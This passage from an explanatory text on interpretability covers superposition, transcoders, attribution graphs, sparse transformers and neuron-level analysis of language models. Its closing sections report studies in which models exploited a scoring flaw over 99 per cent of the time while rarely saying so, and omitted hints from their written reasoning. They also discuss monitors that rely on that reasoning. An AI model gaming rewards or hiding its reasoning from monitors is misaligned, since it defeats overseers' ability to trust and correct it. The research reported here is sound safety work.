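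Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one hour. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. On the seven-hour clock, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. The network can widen this gap by repeating the calculation with hands that turn two and three times as fast and adding the three scores. The right answer then gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5. The real network used five speeds.

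Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights and activity, then tested them by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the five speeds ruined the network's answers, but removing the other wave components did no harm. Since there are only 12,769 possible questions, they could also check the network on all of them.

This is strong evidence against the view that learned weights are unreadable in principle. But a person who searched this network for a remainder calculation would have found nothing, and recognising the method it did use took some mathematics. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a slightly different design can learn another procedure for the same task, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Language models also do many tasks, most of which have no formula to compare the learned method with.

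### One neuron, several concepts

The most direct way to read a language model would be to name each of its neurons, or hidden units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had largely given up on this. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that needs more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

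Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1 | 0 |
| Airport | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Winter | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for any one concept, but the later layers can still recover each of the three. To check for Chile, they multiply each neuron's value by the matching value in the Chile row and add the results. This gives 1 if the text is about Chile and −0.5 if it is about either of the others. If the text mentions both Chile and an airport, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the check for each of these concepts gives 0.5, which is weaker but still positive. If all three concepts appear together, the values cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

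A sparse dictionary exploits the same condition to undo the mixing. Researchers record the neurons' values on a large amount of text and train a second, usually small, network to describe each list of values, x, as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

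(squared error of the description) + λ × (sum of all the f's)

The second term penalizes every entry used, much as CORELS penalizes every rule. In the example, the accurate descriptions with the lowest penalty use the three rows of the table as the dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers don't specify the concepts before training, so they have to read the texts in which a feature is active to find out what it responds to.

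### A readable substitute for part of the model

Features describe what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from one point to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained features to reproduce part of the model's computation. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process each word with neurons like those in the toy flight network. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features in place of the neurons. In the "cross-layer" version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all the later ones, so a concept that the model strengthens repeatedly shows up as a single feature.

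The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. On average, 88 features were active for each word or part of a word in the research model, and 235 in Haiku. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

These errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with features in place of all its neurons, its most likely next word matched the original's in only 50 per cent of cases. They excluded easy cases, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another still applies to a substitute that disagrees with the original on half of the harder cases.

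They reduce the problem by building a separate substitute for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. They replace the neurons with features. Wherever the features fall short, they add an *error node* that supplies exactly the missing amount. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each word draws on the others, and hold them fixed.
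3. They calculate how much each active feature influences each later one.
4. They remove the nodes and edges with little effect on the output.
5. People read examples of text for the remaining features, name them, and group those with similar roles.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the features in one run influenced one another and the output. With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up:

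input to feature t = Σ_s (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a "Texas" feature, it adds 1.2 to the input of "Texas". A "state" feature with an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.3 towards "Texas" adds another 0.3. "Texas" becomes active if the total of 1.5 is above its threshold.

After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error nodes correct for every difference between the two. The matching output is therefore no evidence that they work in the same way, and evidence for that has to come from step 6.

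### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or simply memorised that texts about Dallas and capitals tend to mention Austin. In simplified form, the attribution graph showed both:

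```
capital ----> say a capital ----+
                                |
                                v
Dallas -----> Texas -------> say Austin ----> "Austin"
   |                            ^
   |                            |
   +----------------------------+
```

Lindsey and colleagues then changed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" left "Texas" active, but the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most informative test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model's own weights supplied the step from California to Sacramento. The swap resembles the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. When the replacement was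 not an American state, they sometimes had to insert its features more strongly to change the answer.

In this chain, the edge from Dallas to Texas means that one group of features made another more active. An edge from "thunder" to "lightning" or from "doctor" to "nurse" would mean the same. In a knowledge graph, which the chain resembles, the edge from Dallas to Texas would mean that Dallas is in Texas. The chain's graph also contains no general rule, so the researchers had to compute another graph to learn what the model does with Oakland.

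Some graphs show steps that are not visible in the output. Before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the word that would end that line were often active, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different planned word, the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of trials on 25 poems. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the features.

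### What the graph leaves out

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the difficulty is the familiar one of size. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Removing the less important parts usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph:

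| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can easily follow 27 nodes, but much of the influence then comes from outside the picture.

Other gaps remain at any size. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain them, even when they are the important part. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". In the graph, this answer came from a feature for text that follows "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graph also omits inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

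The substitute can also work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one graph, the cross-layer features hid a sequence in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthened each other. If that sequence also occurs in the original model, leaving it out makes the graph neater but less faithful.

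Their successful interventions are also coarser tests than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer with the strongest effect, though they chose the names and groups before measuring the effects. Such an experiment can confirm that "Texas" matters to the answer, but it leaves most of the graph's exact numbers untested.

### Names that come last

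People can misread the labels on an attribution graph as easily as those on a knowledge graph. The labels come from whoever looked at the examples, and the computation would be the same without them, as in McDermott's renaming test. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels a program had written, but generally found people's more reliable.

People also misread features. Some features in Haiku respond when one number in a sum ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. After looking at examples of text, the researchers mistook one of these for a feature that responds to any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they point out that no such check exists for dozens of slightly different features about refusing a request. The same 6-and-9 feature was also active where people would not expect addition, such as in academic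 references, where the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959.

A label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a "say 'during'" feature should be, but found none. The penalty for using dictionary entries helps to explain why. In the example with two neurons, a text about a Chilean airport needs two entries, "Chile" and "airport", each with a strength of 1. If the dictionary has room for a separate "Chilean airport" entry, that entry alone is enough, with a strength of 1, and the penalty is halved. The "airport" entry is then inactive for airports in Chile, but a reader cannot tell this from its name. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar exception in a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

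Researchers can measure how well such labels predict when a neuron will fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would separate a passage about Denver from one about baking, but might not separate it from one about Utah. One of their neurons for Colorado also responds, rarely, to tornadoes.

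A harder test used the description in place of the neuron. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, then supplied the values that a second model had guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a method could repair. Few names in a knowledge graph have been tested in a comparable way, for example by checking whether the name "flight" predicts which edges have that name.

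Attribution graphs can be useful even when their nodes have no concept labels. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how two language models answered questions from retrieved documents, comparing 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions. The graphs for right answers had longer paths, spread influence over more nodes and depended less on a few hubs. A program could use these differences to flag likely errors.

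### Training a network to have fewer connections

Engineers can train a less tangled model instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

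They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation task, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double marks, and an attention layer copied the result to the end of the text. People could follow this whole circuit connection by connection.

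At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models gave a better trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but only for data whose variables already mean something. Raw text is a different kind of data, and here there was a clear trade-off between interpretability and capability.

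### Were the neurons readable after all?

In 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as dictionary features do. This was surprising because Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on every measure they used.

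In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons in an early image-recognition network, and now argues that the researchers misread them. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two have in common. Other neurons seem to have expanded what they detect during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

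Cammarata also blames the old network's design. When the architecture was improved but the size and training data stayed the same, the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100 per cent. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent of cases had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only 1.7 per cent of an older model's neurons as interpretable. The increase is due partly to better tools and different models, and partly to the definition of interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job.

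Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

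They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So, as in the toy flight network, a fact such as Arica being in Chile still has no single location, but its pieces may be recognisable.

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because the two measure different things. Someone could identify the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to refuse a request or prove a theorem, just as a list of the organisms in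 MYCIN would not reveal its rules.

The number of active neurons also affects how easily a network can be read. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold, which gives a reader more to follow.

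Neurons can be useful even without a complete account of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what they respond to and what they add to the network's computation, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. With the help of neurons, Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Tests of the model's answers alone could easily have missed this.

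### What models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than any graph of features. But this written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path inside the model estimated that the total was near 92, while another used the final digits to determine that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. (Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.) When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately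 learned to add.

That explanation came after the answer, but in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning that models write before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them score points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

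Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may leave out more. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still reveal a plan that a model needs several steps to work out, but the omission of an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

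### From complete explanation to translation

That decline is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. For years its main aim was to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model does not mention and finding its causes. A team at Google DeepMind had similarly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering earlier, and explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

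At ten seconds each, reading one label for every feature in Haiku's largest transcoder would take one person almost 42 years of full-time work, and Haiku was a small model. Lindsey considers the older aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, difficult to achieve, but finds that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with what it calls natural language autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input from an intermediate form written in ordinary language. Anthropic is starting to base its monitors of models in use on such tools, although Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

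This kind of translation is a post-hoc explanation written by another neural network, so it can be fluent but wrong. It has an advantage over written reasoning because it starts from the activity itself, which researchers can change. If the translation for the Dallas prompt mentions Texas, swapping in the features for California should change both the translation and the answer. If only the answer changes, the translation was probably a guess based on the prompt.
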